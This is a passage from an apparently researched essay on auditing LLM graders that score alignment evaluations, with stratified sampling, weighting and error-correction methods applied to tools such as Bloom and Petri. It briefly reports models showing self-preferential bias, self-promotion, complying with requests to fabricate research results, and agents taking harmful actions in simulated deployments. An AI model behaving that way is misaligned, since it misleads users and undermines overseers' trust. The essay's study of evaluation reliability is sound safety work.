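The missed positives are more of a problem. Many of them will be transcripts that the grader scored 4 to 6, just below the threshold and in the group where agreement was weakest. Gupta and colleagues examined the few large disagreements, where one rater gave a low score and the other a high one. They found no systematic error and attributed these cases to very technical transcripts and different readings of borderline behaviour. They don't describe examining cases where one rater gave a medium score and the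 other a high one, although these change the result just as much.

In another of their experiments, they ran each of 50 scenarios five times and scored every run. Scenarios with a very low or very high average score gave similar results each time, while those with middling averages varied most. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an average close to 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation. Each run also produced a new transcript, so the variation comes from the conversations rather than from the grader. Still, a middling scenario may contribute several flags to the reported rate on one occasion and none on the next, while a scenario that always scores about 2 never contributes any.

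The same experiment could also support Gupta and colleagues. A scenario might average 5.5 because all its transcripts are borderline, or because half of them score 2 and half score 9. In the second case, every transcript is easy to grade.

There are reasons to expect Bloom's scores to cluster at the low and high ends of the scale. The model that runs the conversation stops once it judges that the behaviour has appeared, which should leave fewer half-finished cases. In tests of self-preferential bias, it stopped early for this reason in 45% of the runs that allowed 25 turns. Self-preferential bias is also nearly yes-or-no, because the tested model either picks the option with its own name or doesn't. If 70% of an evaluation's transcripts scored 1 or 2 and the rest scored 9 or 10, the argument would work for that evaluation, because the noisy grader above would put fewer than 1% on the wrong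 side of the threshold.

Reporting the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher works less well when the cluster of high scores extends down to that threshold. In one Bloom test of unwarranted optimism, 60% of transcripts scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. Suppose the other 16% scored 4 to 6, and scores were spread evenly within each band. A grader one point stricter would then report a rate of 16% instead of 24%, and one a point more lenient would report 29%. Researchers can check whether their own evaluation has this problem by counting how many transcripts scored 6 or 7.

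The choice of grader also matters. GPT-5's repeated scores for the same transcript varied more when their average was higher, and evaluations count the high-scoring transcripts.

### Twelve behaviours in one correlation

The correlation of 0.86 pools 12 behaviours, so part of it may come from the grader telling behaviours apart. Three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to measure how well the grader ranks transcripts of the same behaviour. A grader that ranked three transcripts at random would get the order right one time in six.

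Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary models with models instructed to behave oddly, which provides some evidence of the grader's reliability on single behaviours. For a tendency to treat objects as having moral worth, the ordinary model's rate was near 0% and the instructed model's was about 70%. The grader failed to separate the two models only on self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, which counts in the grader's favour.

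This test compares extreme groups of models instead of extreme transcripts. It is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference. But most of the GPT models in the benchmark had rates of self-preferential bias between 53% and 61%, and a grader that can tell a rate of 0% from one of 70% may not rank those models correctly.

### How papers from 2026 chose their samples

Other recent papers chose their audit samples in different ways. *SciIntBench* had a language model grade whether other models refuse to help with research misconduct. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) used a grader to check whether flagged messages were really hostile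 to the chatbot.

Three more papers validated their graders in a similar way, though they aren't about alignment. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had a model check factual claims from encyclopedia articles that other models had written. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded formulas that models proposed as scientific laws. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) used a grader to mark short answers as correct or incorrect.

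| Paper | What people labelled | How the researchers chose it | Weighted to match the full set? | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | From across the score range | No | Rank correlation 0.86 |
| *SciIntBench* | 1,000 of 21,600 responses | 200 for each of five prompt framings | Not needed, same shares as the benchmark | Kappa 0.86 |
| Reese and colleagues | All 64 responses | No sampling | Not needed | Kappa 0.74 |
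| Saeed and Razniewski | 99 claims, plus 30 checked against other websites | Equal numbers for each of the grader's verdicts | No | 88% on the 99 claims |
| Huang and colleagues | 135 items for each of three scores | Equal numbers per model, spread evenly over the grader's verdicts | No | Kappa 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Kim | 60 answers | 12 from each of five sets of experiments | No | 83%, kappa 0.65 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 107 messages | First rows of four existing samples | No | 83% to 100%, depending on the sample |

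The last column can't be used to rank the graders, because the papers graded different things, their samples mixed easy and hard items in different proportions, and only two of the samples match the set on which the paper used its grader.

### Agreement within each kind of item

*SciIntBench* has one of the best designs in the table, and its detailed results show how much a single figure can leave out. Each scenario comes in five versions. In one scenario, a researcher's training run has stopped five rounds early. The "most overt" prompt asks whether it is all right to fill in the missing results, and the "overt" prompt tells the model to fill them in and write them up. The "covert" prompt asks how to present the run so that it doesn't weaken the paper. The "most covert" prompt asks for a table row for the final round as if this were routine, and the benign prompt asks for an honest account.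 The table compares GPT-5.5, the main grader, with the majority of three human annotators.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 agrees with majority | Kappa | All three people agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most overt | 88% | 0.62 | 80% |
| Overt | 93% | 0.86 | 93% |
| Covert | 78% | 0.55 | 77% |
| Most covert | 97% | 0.91 | 94% |
| Benign | 99% | 0.87 | 98% |

Agreement was lowest on the "covert" prompts but very high on the "most covert" ones, so subtle wording can't fully explain the disagreement. The kind of request may matter more. In the "overt" and "most covert" prompts, the user asks for a finished product, which the model either writes or doesn't. In the other two groups of misconduct prompts, the user often asks for advice, and a reply can both warn and help. The human annotators also had trouble with these two groups.

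This supports the paper's main finding, that models fail to refuse 72% of the most covert requests, because the grader agreed with people on 97% of those responses. The 45% refusal rate on covert prompts is much less certain.

The overall kappa of 0.86 also overstates how well the grader spots refusals. It fits the published agreement only if the researchers gave benign and misconduct prompts separate labels for compliance and refusal. The grader and the annotators knew which prompts were benign, so they could not confuse the two sets of labels, but separating them lowers chance agreement, which raises kappa. A rough calculation from the benchmark's refusal rates gives a kappa of about 0.77 for the misconduct prompts alone.

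Reese and colleagues labelled all their data instead of a sample. They wrote 16 messages drawing on published descriptions of patients with psychosis, collected replies from four models, and had two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Three language models then answered the same questions, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The first question is nearly factual, while the second needs interpretation. Each figure is based on only 64 replies, but someone who read only the overall kappa of 0.74 might trust these graders to detect embellishment, one of the main dangers.

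Labelling every item doesn't help if the items are unusually clear. All 16 messages describe open delusions or hallucinations, and the researchers note that they included no messages from users without psychosis. The results don't show how well the graders would judge replies to someone whose beliefs are only slightly odd.

### Samples balanced over the grader's verdicts

Saeed and Razniewski's paper shows how a balanced sample can reverse a conclusion. Their grader decided whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. For one model's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the grader rated 68.4% of claims supported, 30.5% insufficient and 1.2% refuted. The audit took 33 claims with each verdict, so "refuted" made up a third of the sample despite being very rare in practice.

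The annotator rejected 4 "supported" verdicts, 6 "refuted" verdicts and 2 "insufficient" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski argue that these errors largely cancel out, because people called 37 claims supported and the grader called 33. They conclude that their 68.4% figure is robust.

The errors can't cancel this way in the full set, because it has very few "refuted" verdicts that could turn out to be supported claims. If people would reject 4 in 33 of the "supported" verdicts, the share of supported claims falls by 8.3 points. Even if every rejected "refuted" or "insufficient" verdict should have been "supported", this would add back only about 2 points. The human figure would therefore be 60% to 62%, lower than the grader's instead of higher. This estimate is rough, because 4 in 33 is compatible with a true error rate from 3% to 28%. The paper also reports 24 refuted claims in total, although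 the annotator accepted 27 "refuted" verdicts, so its counts are slightly inconsistent.

Weighting changes overall agreement much less, from 88% to about 90%. The annotator saw each verdict before agreeing or disagreeing with it, which may have raised both figures.

Huang and colleagues took more care, having five experts label each item without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the formula. The researchers sampled evenly across the grader's verdicts to include enough of the rare ones. They warn that their statistics describe the grader's reliability on this sample "rather than their average agreement over the raw benchmark output".

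In one of their results, the grader scored how much of a hidden law the model had recovered on a five-level scale. It matched the human score exactly on only 67% of items, and nearly all its errors were one level. Quadratically weighted kappa was still 0.84 because the even sampling had spread the scores widely. If half the items had been at one level and a quarter at each adjacent level, errors of the same size would have given a kappa of only about 0.62.

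### Errors that differ between experiments

Sampling equal numbers of answers from each experiment can also leave too few to show whether the grader treats the experiments alike. Kim tested whether showing a model several candidate answers improves its final answer, by comparing accuracy across conditions. The grader rejected 10 of the 26 answers that people accepted, mostly because they were paraphrased or used a different name for the same thing. It never accepted an answer that people rejected.

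If the grader rejected good answers equally often in each condition, its errors would only shrink the differences between conditions. But if one condition produced more paraphrases, the grader would penalise it unfairly. The audit sampled 12 answers from each set of experiments, which is too few to distinguish these cases. Kim acknowledged that the audit didn't rule out such a bias and left the main results uncorrected.

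### An audit of the first rows

Researchers can end up with an unrepresentative sample without deliberately choosing clear cases. Zeng and colleagues searched 777,000 chatbot conversations for messages in which users were hostile to the assistant or tried to coerce it. They flagged messages using a list of hostile phrases and the dataset's moderation labels, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether a sample of the flagged messages were hostile or coercive.

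One author relabelled 107 of the items Claude had judged, without seeing its verdicts, but used the first rows of each file rather than a new random sample. The file of messages caught by the phrase list was sorted by category, so the author's labels for that file covered only profanity. They included no messages flagged as attempts to remove the model's restrictions, which was the largest category after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

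Row order also caused a problem in another file, which held messages that the moderation system had flagged but the phrase list had not. The author agreed with Claude on all of the first 22 rows, but 23% of those messages were aimed at the assistant, compared with 8% in the full sample. A test in the paper showed that this difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper warns that the perfect agreement comes from an unrepresentative group.

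The researchers did weight their estimate of the phrase list's precision, or how often it was right. Precision ranged from 1% for identity-based hate to 82% for attempts to remove restrictions. Overall, it was 37.6% in the labelled sample and 39.5% after they weighted each category by its size. These two figures happen to be close, but they could easily have been far apart because precision varied so much between categories.

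The author also read 29 messages that neither method had flagged, and 4 were missed cases. That suggests a miss rate of 14% among unflagged messages, with an interval from about 6% to 31%. The true uncertainty is greater because all 29 came from one small part of the data.

### Human review in reports from AI labs

Anthropic publishes many alignment results that depend on graders. It says that Petri, a tool it released in 2025, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for signs of misalignment. According to Anthropic, the grader then selects the most concerning transcripts for human review, so this is another case where people read only what the grader flagged.

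In a follow-up to its work on AI agents that take harmful actions, Anthropic ran simulated deployments with Petri, read the transcripts and presented the most compelling ones as case studies. One convincing transcript is enough to show that a model can behave badly, but case studies chosen this way don't measure how often it does so or how often the grader is wrong.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) compared how well different models judge the severity of concerning behaviour. Its reference labels came from a process in which several models reviewed the cases, and it advises readers to treat the results as relative to that process. It also found that Anthropic's models gave very similar judgments. If the models behind the reference labels make the same mistakes as the grader under test, those mistakes are scored as correct, and even a random sample of cases wouldn't reveal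 the problem.

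## How to draw, weight and report a human audit

An auditor can sample some items more heavily than others without distorting the results, as long as they know each item's inclusion probability (its chance of entering the audit sample) and use it in the calculation. They can therefore draw 100 transcripts from each band of grader scores, but it is a mistake to report the plain average of the labels as if the transcripts were a random sample.

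### Weighting the labels

In the invented evaluation, the grader scored 8,000 transcripts low, 1,400 middle and 600 high. Suppose the auditor now has 300 labels and draws 100 transcripts at random from each band. This is called stratified sampling, and the bands are the strata. Each low transcript has a 1 in 80 chance of being drawn, so each labelled one represents 80. Each labelled middle transcript represents 14, and each labelled high one represents 6.

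weight = transcripts in the band / labels in the band = 1 / inclusion probability

On average, people will find the behaviour in 1 of the low transcripts, 30 of the middle ones and 80 of the high ones. The weighted number of positives is

80 × 1 + 14 × 30 + 6 × 80 = 980

which is the number people would find by reading all 10,000. Weighting the negatives in the same way recovers the rest of the population table, and the auditor can calculate any measure from that. The table below uses the same 300 labels with and without weights.

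| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of positives | 37% | 9.8% |
| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of yes-or-no labels | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Correlations between scores work the same way. If x is the grader's score, y the human score and w the weight, then

r = Σw(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σw(x − x̄)² × Σw(y − ȳ)²)

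where x̄ and ȳ are also weighted averages. Unlike the correction for range, this doesn't assume a straight line.

Weighting can't correct the original audit of 50 low and 50 high transcripts. The middle ones had no chance of selection, so the labelled transcripts can't represent them. Weighting those 100 labels would give an estimate of 560 positives and miss all 420 positives in the middle band.

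### Dividing the labels among the bands

The standard error of the estimated number of positives depends on how the auditor divides the labels. If a band contains N transcripts, a share p of them positive, and the auditor labels n, then

standard error = √(Σ N² × p(1 − p) / n)

with the sum taken over the bands. (This leaves out a small reduction for having labelled part of each band.) The error is smallest under Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes n proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). A band gets more labels if it is large or if people's verdicts within it are mixed.

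| How the auditor divides 300 labels | Low | Middle | High | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 240 | about 42 | about 18 | 172 |
| In proportion to band size | 240 | 42 | 18 | 125 |
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Neyman allocation | 142 | 115 | 43 | 97 |

A simple random sample would need about 940 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 300. Proportional allocation takes the same number from each band as a random sample does on average, but it is more precise because a random sample may by chance include too many or too few high transcripts. In this example Neyman allocation is also best for estimating raw agreement, because the grader gives every transcript in a band the same yes-or-no label.

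The exact division isn't critical. Rounding it to 120, 130 and 50 gives a standard error of 98.

The low band remains a weak point because the auditor will usually find only one or two positives among its 142 labels, and each represents 56 transcripts. If the auditor finds none, which has a 24% chance of happening, the estimate will average 900 instead of 980, and the formula will assign the low band zero uncertainty. The auditor should then report an upper limit, which by the rule of three is about 170 missed positives.

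Neyman allocation also requires p for each band, which the audit is meant to estimate. If the auditor expects positives in 0.1% of the low transcripts when the true figure is 1%, the allocation becomes 67, 170 and 63, and the standard error rises to 113. This is larger than the error from an equal division but still much smaller than the error from a random sample.

Using the grader's own confidence to allocate human labels is riskier. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replayed this design and several others on datasets with complete human labels. For 19 question-answering systems, an automatic score estimated whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with proportional allocation, using those scores to guess where human labels would vary had effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase.

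The worst result came from a system whose top band had scores close to 1, although people accepted only 77% of the answers in it. The rule treats labels in such a band as almost uninformative, so it cut them from 25 to 5. For the system with the best result, people gave the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest bands, so moving labels elsewhere did no harm. An auditor who has only the scores can't tell which case applies.

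Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation and a weighted average of the human labels. On their preference datasets, leaving out the score bands raised the squared error by between 7% and 62%. Proportional allocation is the safer choice when nobody knows how common the behaviour is in the low band. If 5% of the low-band transcripts in the example were positive, the standard error would be 160 with proportional allocation and 187 with an equal division. But proportional allocation gives the high band only 18 labels, too few to measure how often the grader's flags are right, so an equal division is a reasonable compromise for a rare behaviour.

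A pilot can supply the missing values of p, but it makes the audit somewhat more complex. Liu and colleagues found that allocation based on a pilot often helped on the question-answering data if they kept it close to the allocation based on scores. However, when they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the same approach beat allocation based on scores alone in just one of eight tests.

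### Savings when the grader's label defines the strata

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels stratifying saves in an audit of a grader. It used three Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) collections in which people had rated how relevant documents were to search queries: the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections and a 5% sample of Robust 2004 (about 15,000 query-document pairs). The graders were three fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B.

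The researchers drew one item at a time, revealed its human label and recalculated the 95% confidence interval. They stopped once the margin of error, half the interval's width, was 0.05 or less. They repeated this ten times for each setting and averaged the number of labels used.

For mean absolute error, stratifying by the grader's label alone reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 76%, from 1,045 to 246 with Llama on Robust 2004. Stratifying by both that label and the probability the model had assigned to it gave the largest reduction, about 86%, from 824 to 115 with Qwen on Robust 2004. Reductions were smaller on the Deep Learning collections, where stratifying by the grader's label alone saved 12% to 51%.

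The grader's label was also the best single predictor of whether the grader was right in all nine combinations of grader and collection. The grader's probability and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model's own output was, predicted errors less well. The label takes no extra work to collect and is available even when a company doesn't publish its model's probabilities.

If an audit stops as soon as its interval looks narrow, a run that happens to find few errors early on may end too soon. The average estimates of the mean absolute error over ten runs were close to the true values, but those averages don't show how far off a single audit might be. Fixing the number of labels in advance prevents an audit from stopping early by chance.

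The savings were much smaller for kappa. Kappa isn't an average over items, so the auditor can't calculate it in each stratum and take a weighted mean. Merlo and colleagues used an estimator by the statistician Stephen Stehman, which first estimates the counts for the whole population. Let N be the number of items and D the estimated number on which the grader and people agree. For each label, multiply the number of items that the grader gave that label by the estimated number that people would give it, then add these products to get C. Then

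kappa = (N × D − C) / (N² − C)

In the example with 10,000 transcripts, D is 9,380 and C is 600 × 980 + 9,400 × 9,020, or about 85.4 million. The formula gives the correct value, 0.58.

Stehman's estimator works only when the strata are the grader's labels, and Merlo and colleagues know of no version for other strata. An auditor with three score bands and a yes-or-no label can still calculate kappa from the weighted table, as above, and get an approximate interval by repeatedly resampling the labelled transcripts within each band. The interval is unreliable if a band contains only one or two positives.

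On the Deep Learning collections, the estimator needed up to 20% fewer labels than simple random sampling to estimate kappa. On Robust 2004, it needed more. For Qwen, it needed 1,512 labels instead of 950, and its estimates averaged 0.130 when the true kappa was 0.211, an error larger than the margin the procedure was supposed to guarantee. The researchers blame the lopsided strata, since the graders had marked over 85% of the pairs irrelevant. Alignment evaluations for rare behaviours are usually at least as lopsided, so auditors shouldn't expect the estimator to save many labels when estimating kappa.

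### Correcting the flagged share

Lee and colleagues use human labels to correct the evaluation's main result instead of only checking the grader. Their starting point is the relation between the true share of positives and the share the grader reports. Solving it for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J. In the example, the grader flags 6% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 0.490 and a specificity of 0.987 in the population. The formula gives 0.047 / 0.477, or 9.8%, which is the correct rate.

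The extremes-only audit found a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.83. With those rates the formula gives

(0.06 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.83 − 1) = −13%

With a specificity of 0.83, the grader would flag about 17% of transcripts even if none showed the behaviour. It flagged only 6%, so the formula gives a negative number of positives. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flagged share and the error rates, and they cut it off at 0 and 1. For this audit, the whole interval lies below zero, so software that applied the cut-off would report 0% to 0%.

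An auditor who gets a negative share can tell that something is wrong, but other unrepresentative audits give wrong answers that look plausible, as the earlier audit of mostly clear cases did.

The correction still works if the behaviour is more or less common in the audit than in the evaluation, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues simulated an evaluation in which half the answers were correct and varied the share of correct answers in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%. Theirs was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased. An auditor can therefore use a balanced sample if the positives and negatives are each drawn at random.

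The correction fails if the auditor chose items by the grader's score or picked clear cases, because either choice changes the measured error rates. If the grader's errors depend on something observable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and then averaging.

If the auditor drew the sample from the evaluation itself and weighted it by score band, the correction is unnecessary, because putting the weighted sensitivity and specificity into the formula returns the weighted share of positives, 9.8%, which the auditor already has. The formula is more useful for applying existing labels to a new batch of transcripts, but its assumption is also most likely to fail in that case.

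*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when researchers reuse one set of error rates for two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw grades put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting those grades with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind that excluded the true difference.

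Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but produced an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. In the same study, the two models were almost equally accurate on mathematics questions, and the difference in J between them was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference between the models. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates safely.

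The correction can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate the grader must be for the correction to improve precision. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the items are positive. By the same formula, both must be at least 93% when 10% are positive and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, 300 random labels give a standard error of 172 without the grader and 231 with the correction.

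### Other ways to use the grader's scores

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label differently. In its simplest form,

estimate = grader's average over all items + average of (human label − grader's label) over the audited items

In the example, the grader misses the behaviour in 5% of transcripts and raises false alarms in 1.2%, so the estimate averages 6% + 5% − 1.2% = 9.8%. With 300 random labels, the standard error is 142, lower than either result above. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, this method always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method also works better with a bad grader. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version that measured the errors separately for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

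Prediction-powered inference still needs a random sample or weights. With the unweighted labels from the extremes-only audit, it gives an estimate of −3.5%. Much of its advantage disappears once the auditor has stratified by score, because both methods use the same information. After Liu and colleagues divided each group of items into ten score bands, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. In the example, 300 labels drawn in proportion to band size have a standard error of 125 without any correction.

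Kim, who criticizes convenience samples, treats an audit as two-phase sampling, in which the grader scores everything and people label a subsample with known inclusion probabilities. The proposed estimator combines the weighted human labels with predictions from the grader's scores. Because the auditor sets the inclusion probabilities, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid.

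This framework gives a formula for the number of labels. If the auditor wants the precision of n* human labels, the grader scores N items, people label a share π of them, and the grader's scores explain a share R² of the variance in human labels, then

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

Kim finds that if the grader's scores predict human labels with an R² of 0.70, 65 human labels plus grader scores on 2,000 items give the same precision as 200 human labels alone. Scoring more items cannot reduce the number of human labels needed below n* × (1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the grader. In this example, that minimum is 60.

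An R² of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, which many graders don't reach on subjective tasks. With a correlation of 0.50, the minimum is 150 labels instead of 60. An extreme-case pilot drawn from the top and bottom tenths of scores would show a correlation of about 0.72 for the same grader, which would make the minimum appear to be 96. An auditor who ordered 96 labels would get the precision of about 128 labels, not 200.

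Kim also finds that sampling two strata at different rates, rather than at a single rate, saved up to 12.9% of the labels when the grader was good in one stratum and bad in the other, but only about 2% when the gap was moderate. Those calculations assume that human labels vary equally in both strata. For rare behaviours they don't, and the savings can be larger. In the example, proportional allocation would need 500 labels to match Neyman allocation with 300. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a version of Neyman's rule for estimators that also use the grader's predictions. This version takes more labels from strata where the grader's errors vary most.

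Some methods choose a particular subset, so each item's probability of inclusion is no longer known. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the grader agrees with several other models over all the items, then draws 20 random subsets and has people label the one whose agreement is closest to the overall value. In tests with 5 to 50 labels from sets of 300 items, this reduced the average error in estimating correlations and similar measures by 18.7% compared with random selection. The researchers estimate that it saves 32.5% of labels.

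In a single trial, though, Metric Match beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels it was close to even. It also relies on other models to stand in for people, which is a weakness if the models share errors that people don't make. The "stratified" method that it beats takes equal numbers at every grader score and then calculates the correlation without weights, which is the mistake described at the start of this section. Beating that method is little evidence that Metric Match would beat stratified sampling done properly.

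The best of the selection methods in the earlier workshop paper by Unell and colleagues first sorts the items into clusters. Their poster reports an improvement of up to 31% for small numbers of labels, lower than the 41% in the abstract. These methods suit a team that can afford 20 or 30 expert labels and wants a rough idea of a grader's quality. They are less suitable for a published error rate, because a reader can't calculate an ordinary confidence interval from a subset chosen for its properties.

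Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep the Rogan–Gladen model but estimate the true share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate together. They confine the last two to ranges calculated from the human labels, so that the estimates don't drift to implausible values when those labels are scarce. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also stratified by the grader's confidence.

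The ranges are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, which are fairly narrow. If the labels came from the extremes-only audit, those intervals would exclude both the true sensitivity and the true false positive rate, and the method could not reach the right answer however many transcripts the grader scored.

### A procedure for an alignment evaluation

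The steps below use only random sampling within bands and weighted averages. They assume that the grader has already scored every transcript.

1. Before anyone labels anything, fix the list of transcripts that the results will describe, the version of the grader, its instructions and the decision threshold. If the audit leads to changes in the instructions, the new grader needs new labels, because the old ones helped to shape it.

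2. Sort the transcripts into a few score bands, with a boundary at the threshold, and draw at random from every band. Three to five bands are usually enough. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, using ten bands for each of four task groups left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five bands per group did better.

3. Give extra labels to the band just below the threshold and to the unflagged transcripts in general. In the example, the middle band contains 14% of the transcripts but 420 of the grader's 620 errors. The low band needs many labels because it is so large that even a 1% miss rate matters.

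4. Have at least two people label each transcript without seeing the grader's verdict, or at least each transcript in the bands near the threshold. Keep the ones they disagree about. A split between two people can count as half a positive, and the weighted average then estimates the share of people who would call a transcript positive.

5. Weight every label by the size of its band divided by the number of labels in it. Calculate sensitivity, specificity, kappa and correlation from the weighted data, and keep the weights in the published file so that other researchers don't average the labels without them.

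6. Report the results for each band and each behaviour with intervals, as well as the overall figures.

7. Repeat the audit when the grader, its instructions or the models under test change. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its interval. If J is low or differs a lot between models, the researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better result.

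A report on one behaviour in the example might include the following table, based on 300 labels and typical counts.

| Grader's score | Transcripts | Labelled | Positive | Share positive, with 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–3 | 8,000 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% (0.1% to 4.6%) |
| 4–6 | 1,400 | 130 | 39 | 30% (23% to 38%) |
| 7–10 | 600 | 50 | 40 | 80% (67% to 89%) |

These counts give a weighted estimate of 967 positives, or 9.7%, with an approximate interval from 7.8% to 11.5%. The single positive in the low band could represent anywhere from about 10 to more than 360 transcripts, so if the overall interval is wrong, it is more likely to be too low than too high. Readers whose transcripts have a different mix of scores can reweight the table's three rows, provided that the share of positives within each band is about the same in both sets.

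In their cost example for medical texts, Unell and colleagues assume five minutes per label and experts who charge $500 an hour. At those rates, 300 labels would cost $12,500, and a simple random sample with the same precision would cost about $39,000. Long agent transcripts may take much longer than five minutes each, and having two people read everything doubles the cost.

Few teams could collect 300 labels for every combination of model and behaviour. For Bloom's benchmark, that would mean reading every transcript. A more realistic audit might divide 300 labels among four behaviours and three score bands, which leaves 25 for each combination of behaviour and band. If people agreed with the grader on 80% of the transcripts in one combination, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a grader that fails badly on one behaviour, but not to compare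 two models whose rates differ by a few points or to tell whether the grader treats those models differently. The team could assign more labels to the comparisons that matter most and make weaker claims about the others.

A simple random sample is often the better choice for a small team. It avoids the risk of forgetting to apply weights, because it needs none, and the standard formulas work on it directly. If a behaviour appears in a third of transcripts, 300 random labels will include about 100 positives, and stratifying by score band may not be worth the extra work. Stratifying is most useful when the behaviour is rare, because a random sample of 300 would then contain only a handful of positives, too few to give a useful estimate of how many the grader misses.
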